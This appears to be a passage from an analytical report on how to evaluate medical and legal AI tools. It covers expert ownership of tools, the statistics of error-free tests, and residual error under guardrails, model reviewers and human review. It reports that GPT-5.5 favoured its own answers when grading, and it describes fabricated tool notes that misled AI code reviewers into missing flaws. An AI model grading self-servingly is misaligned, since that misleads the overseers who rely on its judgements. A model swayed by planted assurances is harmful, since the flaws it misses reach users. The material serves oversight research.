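| Specialist tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Real clinical questions | 100, from an organisation's ChatGPT system | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Physicians who graded | 12, at one institution | 149, in 36 US states |
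| Grading | Each answer separately | Two answers side by side |
| Rated higher | General models | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the type of tool that the questions came from performed better. This may be because, as Feng and colleagues suggest, clinicians use the two types for different purposes, so a sample of questions from either type will contain more that suit it.

The origin of the questions can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because both also used HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI. In the NYU Langone study, AI models graded the HealthBench answers, and GPT scored 88.0% against 62.6% for OpenEvidence, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. In the other study, physicians compared answers to a sample of HealthBench questions and again preferred OpenEvidence. The grading method and the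 newer versions of the tools may both have contributed to the difference.

Each study also has a possible conflict of interest. OpenEvidence supplied the questions for Feng and colleagues, emailed the survey and paid the physicians. Of the 12,000 physicians who got the email, 1.2% finished the evaluation. None of the paper's authors works for the company, and the statistician didn't know which model was which during the analysis. OpenEvidence accuses the NYU Langone researchers of an undisclosed conflict, saying they had asked for access to its software for a competing in-house tool. Oermann replies that they disclosed their relevant interests as the journal and their institution require.

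Even if we accept the result in favour of OpenEvidence, it doesn't give an error rate. Physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in about 15%. They rated the other 40% or so equal, which could mean both answers were right or both were wrong. The median time per comparison was about two minutes, too short to open many sources. Length also seems to have influenced the ratings. Every system came out ahead on accuracy when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer 83% of the time. A fluent answer that reversed a trial's result could easily be judged more accurate under these conditions.

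Smaller studies are divided too. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, blinded raters from several centres preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking to both OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, which is certified in the EU as a class IIb medical device, the second-highest of the four main risk classes. *GastroGPT* found the reverse on simulated cases, where blinded experts gave a custom gastroenterology model 8.3 out of 10 on average and the general models between 5.6 and 7.8. However, the team that ran the test had also developed the custom model.

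### Why specialist models fall behind

Some specialist products go further than a curated collection and train the model itself on text from the field. General models have caught up with such products before. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Microsoft researchers used carefully designed prompts to make GPT-4 outperform Med-PaLM 2, a leading medical model at the time, on sets of medical questions. (Microsoft was a major investor in GPT-4's developer.)

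*BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical texts, suggests why specialist medical models may not make fewer errors. Many start from a general model that is out of date by the time their training is finished. They also learn mostly from published research, which reads very differently from patients' records. A hospital that buys one may therefore get better medical vocabulary but weaker reasoning.

Experts often need a model to reason about a particular case. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) tested nine models on 4,844 questions from meetings in which specialists discuss how to treat a cancer patient. The medical models did no better than the general ones. The researchers think that these questions depend more on the details of the case than on general medical knowledge. If so, extra training on medical text does little to stop a model from applying a correct rule to the wrong case.

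The specialist tools' most consistent advantage is better sources. The legal products beat ChatGPT on authority but not on accuracy. OpenEvidence's biggest lead in the main analysis was also for source quality, where its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 39 percentage points, compared with 25 for accuracy. Better sources make an answer easier to confirm, but this advantage depends on how carefully people read them. The dermatologists who wrongly thought a cited passage supported their tool's answer were also using a tool with good sources.

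Doctors may already be choosing between specialist and general tools according to the task. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. In the same article, MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi sees too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

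### Ownership as a procedure

None of these comparisons varied who was responsible for a tool while keeping its tasks and documents the same. They can't show whether ownership by experts reduces errors, so the case for it rests on how it would work. In a law firm's contracts team, it might look like this:

1. Contract lawyers write test questions from closed files, where they have the documents and know the answer. Some of the questions should have a trap, such as a contract that requires a signed letter.
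2. They decide before the test how many errors, and of which kinds, would prevent the tool's release.
3. They approve every change to the documents or the model, and repeat the test after each one.
4. They log each error that staff report, find its cause and write a new test question from it.
5. A named lawyer has the authority to close a topic or withdraw the whole tool the same day.

The first step is easy to get wrong. Vals AI's law firms supplied two questions that named the wrong jurisdiction, and the researchers noticed only after collecting the answers. They could repeat one question but had to drop the other. Graders also disagree. A fourth person at Stanford independently marked 48 answers and agreed with the original verdict on 85% of them. If two lawyers disagree about one answer in seven, they will struggle to establish that a tool is wrong only once in a hundred. They should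 at least discuss the disputed answers before counting them.

Feng and colleagues' results are evidence against letting a language model do the grading, even though it would be much cheaper. They had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but often disagreed about the order of the others, and GPT-5.5 markedly favoured its own answers. The three models' combined ranking had almost no correlation with the physicians' ranking (−0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). That figure is rough because there were only four systems to rank, but a firm should still compare an automated grader with its own experts before relying on it.

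Approving model changes is difficult when the vendor controls the model. OpenEvidence had no version number when Feng and colleagues tested it, so they could identify it only by date. A hospital that tests such a tool in June has no version number to check whether its doctors are using the same tool in September. The hospital could ask the vendor for notice of changes, or repeat part of the test every month.

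In *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues similarly match controls to types of error. For outdated references, they recommend collections that record each document's version and period of validity, checks that documents are current, and formal control of changes. For misread policies, they recommend checking individual claims and having a person review the answer. For an overconfident tone, they recommend calibration and a policy on when the tool should decline to answer.

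The strongest argument for having domain experts own a tool is that many settings that seem technical depend on expert judgement. Shoeibi and colleagues work in EY's technology division, where three of the four lead the function that assesses AI risks and reviews outside models. Such a team can build the data field that records when a document stops being valid, but filling it in correctly may take a lawyer, because an old regulation can still govern contracts signed while it was in force.

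In *Please stay seated*, the gastroenterologist Siau (2025) warns that published medical evidence includes flawed studies and conflicting guidelines, which a model may absorb if experts don't filter the evidence. His argument supports expert control of the documents more than it supports a specialist model. If a hospital keeps its document collection and test questions separate from the model, it can replace the model with a better one and run the same tests again.

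### What a test without errors can prove

Suppose the contract lawyers put 200 new questions to the tool and find no errors. The tool could still have an error rate of about 1.5%. If each answer has a chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, it is approximately

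p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With n = 200, this gives 3/200, or 1.5%. A tool that is wrong 1.5% of the time would pass the test without an error about once in 20 attempts. At that rate, the firm's lawyers would get about 150 wrong answers a year if they asked it 10,000 questions.

| Test questions, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
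| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the 200 questions divide evenly among the four kinds of error, the first row also applies to each kind. Only 50 questions could then expose a reversed holding, so the tool might still reverse the holding in about 6% of such cases.

A release threshold of no errors can also reject good tools. A tool that is wrong only 0.5% of the time has a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of answering 200 questions without an error, so the firm would reject it nearly two times in three. Allowing one error would let more good tools through, but the upper bound on the error rate after one error in 200 is about 2.4%. The lawyers need more questions to reliably accept good tools and reject bad ones. At 15 minutes per answer, grading 200 takes 50 hours and grading 3,000 takes 750.

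The calculation also assumes that graders notice every error. If they notice only 60%, a clean result on 200 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.5% (1.5%/0.6). Graders who check each answer against a reference answer that colleagues wrote from the file should notice more errors than reviewers who have only the model's answer.

The formula also stops applying once the team has fitted the tool to the test questions. Suppose the tool fails on eight of 200 questions, and the team adjusts its instructions until all eight answers are right. The tool now gets 200 out of 200 on the same test, but the team needs to test it on questions that nobody used while making the changes. The old questions are still useful for checking whether a change has brought back a known error.

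The questions must also resemble what staff will ask. Closed files over-represent matters the firm has handled before, but lawyers may use the tool most often for unfamiliar ones. Sampling real requests, as Feng and colleagues did, is better in this respect, provided experts then work out the right answers.

### Objections to domain ownership

Even with good tests, the remaining errors inside the field will look plausible. Experts who test a tool carefully will probably remove its cruder mistakes, such as invented court judgments, but miss those they find hard to recognise themselves. A lawyer using the tool will then meet fewer errors, but a larger share of them will be subtle.

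A specialist label could also make people check less. A lawyer who sees "approved by the contracts team" above an answer may reasonably trust it more than an answer from a general chatbot. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people with more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In a hypothetical example, a general model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and lawyers adopt 40% of those, so 40 errors get through. An approved tool gets only 60 wrong, but lawyers adopt 70% of them, so 42 get through. The blinded comparisons above can't supply real figures because they hid each tool's name from the physicians.

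Building a tool in-house may shift more of the legal risk to the firm. If a product it bought fails, the firm might have a claim against the vendor, depending on the contract, but it has no such claim for the parts it built itself. The firm's error log could also become evidence in a negligence case if it shows that the firm knew about a fault and left the tool running. This risk is a good reason to act on logged errors quickly, but it might also tempt staff to leave errors out of the log.

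Finally, when a scoped tool does not answer a question, staff may ask a general model instead. Suppose a firm's lawyers ask 1,000 questions, 700 of them about contracts. A general model would get 35 of the contract questions wrong (5%) and 60 of the other 300 (20%), making 95 errors. The firm introduces a contract tool that gets only 21 of the 700 wrong (3%) and does not answer the rest. If the lawyers take those 300 questions to the general model, the total is 81. Errors on contract questions fall by 40%, but the firm's total falls by only 15%. Rodman's habit of taking tricky cases to a general model suggests that the questions outside a scoped tool may often be the hardest.

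The firm could forbid general tools, but lawyers would then have to research 300 questions without AI, and some would probably break the rule. If the firm instead provided an approved general tool for those questions, with stricter confirmation, it could at least see what its lawyers ask and how often the answers are wrong.

An experiment could separate the effect of ownership from the effects of scope and retrieval. A large firm might give several offices the same model, documents and permitted tasks. In half of the offices, contract lawyers would run the tests, approve changes and keep the error log. In the others, the technology department would do this work with the same budget. After six months, independent lawyers would grade a random sample of answers from both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 3%, they would need to grade about 1,500 answers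 from each group, and more if errors cluster within offices.

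## How much error remains when the defences are combined

A firm that has a contract tool, a guardrail and a lawyer's review still lets some wrong answers through. An earlier example assumed that lawyers correct every answer the guardrail flags, but in practice they will dismiss some correct warnings. A formula for the residual error rate R therefore needs two acceptance rates:

R = p[(1 − d)·a + d·b]

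Here p is the share of answers that are wrong, and d is the share of those wrong answers that the guardrail flags. Lawyers adopt a share a of the wrong answers the guardrail misses and a share b of those it flags. The formula adapts a model built for radiologists whose software marks suspicious areas on X-rays (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003, *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*).

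Measured detection and acceptance rates vary too much between studies to give standard values, so this example uses assumed figures. Of 1,000 answers, 60 are wrong (p = 6%). The guardrail flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Lawyers accept 80% of the unflagged wrong answers and 30% of the flagged ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42 | 94 | 136 |
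| Not flagged | 18 | 846 | 864 |

Lawyers adopt about 14 of the 18 unflagged errors and 13 of the 42 flagged ones, so 27 wrong answers are used and R is 2.7%. Only about 2% of unflagged answers are wrong, so lawyers may be tempted to stop checking them.

The false alarm rate doesn't appear in the formula, but it can raise b, since fewer than a third of the 136 flags mark real errors. The formula also leaves out errors that lawyers introduce. If they replace 5% of the 94 flagged but correct answers with wrong ones, they add about five errors to the 27.

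### Adding a scoped tool

Suppose a scoped tool halves the number of wrong answers to 30. If nothing else changes, R also halves, and between 13 and 14 errors reach use.

But a better tool may change the other inputs. A curated collection mainly prevents invented citations, which a guardrail with citation lookup would usually have caught. If the guardrail would have flagged all 30 of the errors that the tool avoids, 12 flagged and 18 unflagged errors remain. The guardrail's detection rate falls from 70% to 40%, even though the guardrail is unchanged. 18 errors reach use, so halving the tool's errors cuts the errors in the firm's advice by only a third.

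### When a clean result makes reviewers less careful

As with uncertainty scores, lawyers may check less carefully when an answer carries no warning, which would raise a. If lawyers without a guardrail would adopt half of the 60 wrong answers, 30 would reach use. The guardrail in the example lowers this to 27, but if a rises from 80% to 95%, the number is almost 30 again.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, found such an effect among professional readers of breast X-rays. Twenty readers examined 60 cases, half of them cancers, using software that marks suspicious areas, and 19 others examined the same cases without it. The researchers chose many cancers that the software had missed, including nine in which it had marked nothing. Readers with the software caught 21% of these unmarked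 cancers, and readers without it caught 46%. After the researchers excluded cancers that were probably impossible to see, the figures were 33% and 54%.

Readers with the software therefore missed 67% of the visible cancers that it left unmarked, while readers without it missed 46%. Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. The readers with the software also knew from an earlier trial that it rarely missed a cancer, which may have made them trust it more. Lawyers who have used a good guardrail for months would likewise know that it rarely misses an error.

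A language model that reviews another tool's results can be misled in the same way. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models look for security flaws in code and gave them notes in the style of a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances significantly lowered the detection rate for real flaws in five of eleven model configurations, by 11 to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy.

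One of the models, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually refute an assurance but often didn't check it during the audit. Checking the claims in a separate call, and showing the model which ones the code contradicted, raised its detection of flaws under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify at first seemed to help even more, but that result did not replicate on new code.

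The notes were fabricated and the task was coding, so the size of the effect may differ for legal answers. Still, a firm that passes a groundedness check's "supported" verdict to a reviewing model risks the same problem. It would be safer to have a separate model call compare the claim with the court judgment first.

### Why separate failure rates can't be multiplied

If a guardrail misses 30% of errors and lawyers miss 50%, the two together will miss as few as 15%, or nine of 60 wrong answers, only when the errors that the guardrail misses are no harder for lawyers to catch than the rest. The same condition applies to adding a second reviewer.

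Suppose instead that 30 of the errors are easy, such as invented citations, and 30 are hard, such as reversed holdings.

| | Guardrail misses | Lawyers miss | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 easy errors | 5% | 10% | 0.15 |
| 30 hard errors | 55% | 90% | 14.85 |
| All 60 | 30% | 50% | 15 |

The average failure rates are the same as the vendor's, but 15 errors get past both defences instead of nine. Strigini and colleagues express the difference as a covariance:

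P(both miss) = P(guardrail misses) × P(lawyer misses) + covariance

In the example this is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.25, and a quarter of 60 is 15. The covariance is positive if the two defences tend to miss the same errors, zero if their misses are unrelated, and negative if each tends to catch errors the other misses.

The formula for *R* avoids the mistake only if the firm measures *a* on errors that the guardrail missed. Here that rate is 15 out of 18, or 83%. A firm that used its lawyers' overall miss rate of 50% would underestimate *R*.

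In Alberdi and colleagues' data, people's errors overlapped with the software's even when they never saw its output. Readers without the software missed 10% of the cancers it had marked correctly, but 54% of those it had left unmarked. Excluding cancers that were probably invisible, they still missed 46% of the unmarked ones. In the dermatology study described earlier, unaided physicians also did much worse on the questions their tool got wrong.

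Strigini and colleagues also show why a better average detection rate may achieve little. In their example, 90% of cancers are easy to detect and 10% are difficult, and readers using the software miss 18.9% overall. Cutting the software's failures tenfold on the easy cases lowers the miss rate only to 18.7%, because readers usually find those cancers anyway. The same improvement on the difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. For a law firm, a guardrail that catches a few more reversed holdings could help more than one that catches many more invented citations.

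### How often different models make the same mistakes

Adding a second language model as a reviewer is cheaper than adding a second lawyer, but models also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

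The overlap was even greater on legal questions. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

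These figures do not necessarily conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that one model repeated only 9.6% of another's consistent errors, because the denominators differ. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues count every question on which the first model was consistently wrong. If a second model is wrong on 40% of the questions the first model got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats 24% of the first model's errors. Multiple-choice questions also raise agreement because they offer few wrong answers, and on a yes-or-no question two models that are both wrong must agree.

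The effect on a panel of models can be expressed as a number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

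The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Some of these items are ambiguous, and "wrong" means only that a model disagreed with most people, so the figures may differ for questions with a definite answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten other judges, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

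### One model reviewing another

A reviewing model can still help if it finds some errors that the first model misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Together, one review by the same model in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%).

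It is unclear whether the gain came from using a different model or simply a better reviewer, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. The mixed pair also did worse than independent reviewers would have. Claude found 56 errors on its own and GPT-5.4 found 64, so if their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about

150 × (94/150) × (86/150) ≈ 54

errors. They missed 65. Song's figures are rough, since an automatic program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The pair of reviews behind the main result was also among the better ones across several runs.

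Omissions were among the hardest errors for the models to catch. Claude caught 19% of the planted cases of missing functionality and GPT-5.4 caught 21%, compared with 48% and 58% of factual errors. *One note in three* (2026), which examines AI-written clinical notes, reports the same weakness. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, model judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at separating notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. A second model would therefore add little protection against the email answer that leaves out the required copy, and a lawyer who hasn't read the whole notice clause would miss the omission too.

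### A check and human review measured together

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured an automated check and human review on the same task in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They had a fact-checking model with web search judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini was accurate. The model's confidence was the share of repeated runs that gave the same verdict. People recruited online judged the 280 sentences on which confidence was 62% or lower, and the team kept the model's verdict for the rest.

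| Who judged the sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% |
| Model alone | 87.7% |
| Model, with people judging the low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the model had found | 91.3% |

The combination worked because people were better than the model on the 280 doubtful sentences (71.3% correct against 60.5%). But nobody reviewed the other 1,638 sentences, and the published percentages imply that the model was wrong on about 125 of them. In the best version of the system, these errors make up about three-quarters of the remaining wrong verdicts.

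When people saw only the search results and quotations, they did better than unaided people if the model was right and no worse if it was wrong. When they also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unaided people on the sentences it had misjudged. Showing a verdict can therefore raise the term a in the formula, while showing only the evidence need not.

Practice may explain part of the rise to 91.3%, because people who had done the task before could take part in the later, assisted round. In a third round, people had improved so much that the combination reached 90.3% without assistance, and seeing the evidence no longer helped them. The participants weren't experts, and the results count correct verdicts rather than wrong answers that get used, so they don't give a value for R.

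Another drawback of sending doubtful cases to people is that they may adopt the model's wrong answers if they see them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. The most effective form of help raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right, but did not reliably raise it where the model was wrong.

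### Which input matters most, and what to log

Halving each input in the 1,000-answer example shows how much R depends on it. For the detection rate, this means halving the share of errors that the guardrail misses.

| Input | Change | Errors that reach use (27 before) | What the firm must log |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 6% to 3% | 13.5 | Expert grades for a random sample of the tool's original answers |
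| a | 80% to 40% | 19.8 | Lawyers' decisions on unflagged answers, with expert grades for a sample |
| b | 30% to 15% | 20.7 | Lawyers' decisions on flagged answers, with expert grades |
| 1 − d | 30% to 15% | 22.5 | The guardrail's result for every graded answer, flagged or not |

Reducing the tool's own errors has the largest effect, because every other term is multiplied by p. Improving the guardrail has the smallest effect, because lawyers still adopt 30% of the errors it flags, so even a guardrail that flagged every error would leave 18 in use. If lawyers ignored flags, a and b would be equal and the detection rate would make no difference.

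If lawyers checked all 136 flagged answers carefully enough to adopt none of the wrong ones, they would prevent 12.6 errors, or one for every 11 answers checked. Checking the 864 unflagged answers equally well would prevent 14.4 errors, or one for every 60. A firm with little time may therefore do better to first make sure that lawyers act on flags, as long as the guardrail doesn't raise too many false alarms.

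The rate a is the hardest to measure. Only about 2% of unflagged answers are wrong, so experts would have to grade about 4,800 of them to find 100 errors. At 15 minutes each, that takes 1,200 hours. Planted errors would save most of this time, and could also show whether a clean result makes lawyers less careful. To test this, the firm would hide the guardrail's result on a random half of the planted errors that the guardrail missed, then compare how often lawyers adopt the errors in each half.

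R is easier to estimate. Experts can grade a random sample of answers in the form lawyers used, which also captures mistakes the lawyers introduced. If 27 of 1,000 are wrong, the true rate is probably between about 1.8% and 3.9%. The log should also record what kind of error each one is and the versions of the model and guardrail. *One note in three* reports that thresholds set on its benchmark did not carry over to notes from commercial products, so a firm can't assume its old detection rate still holds after it changes its tool.
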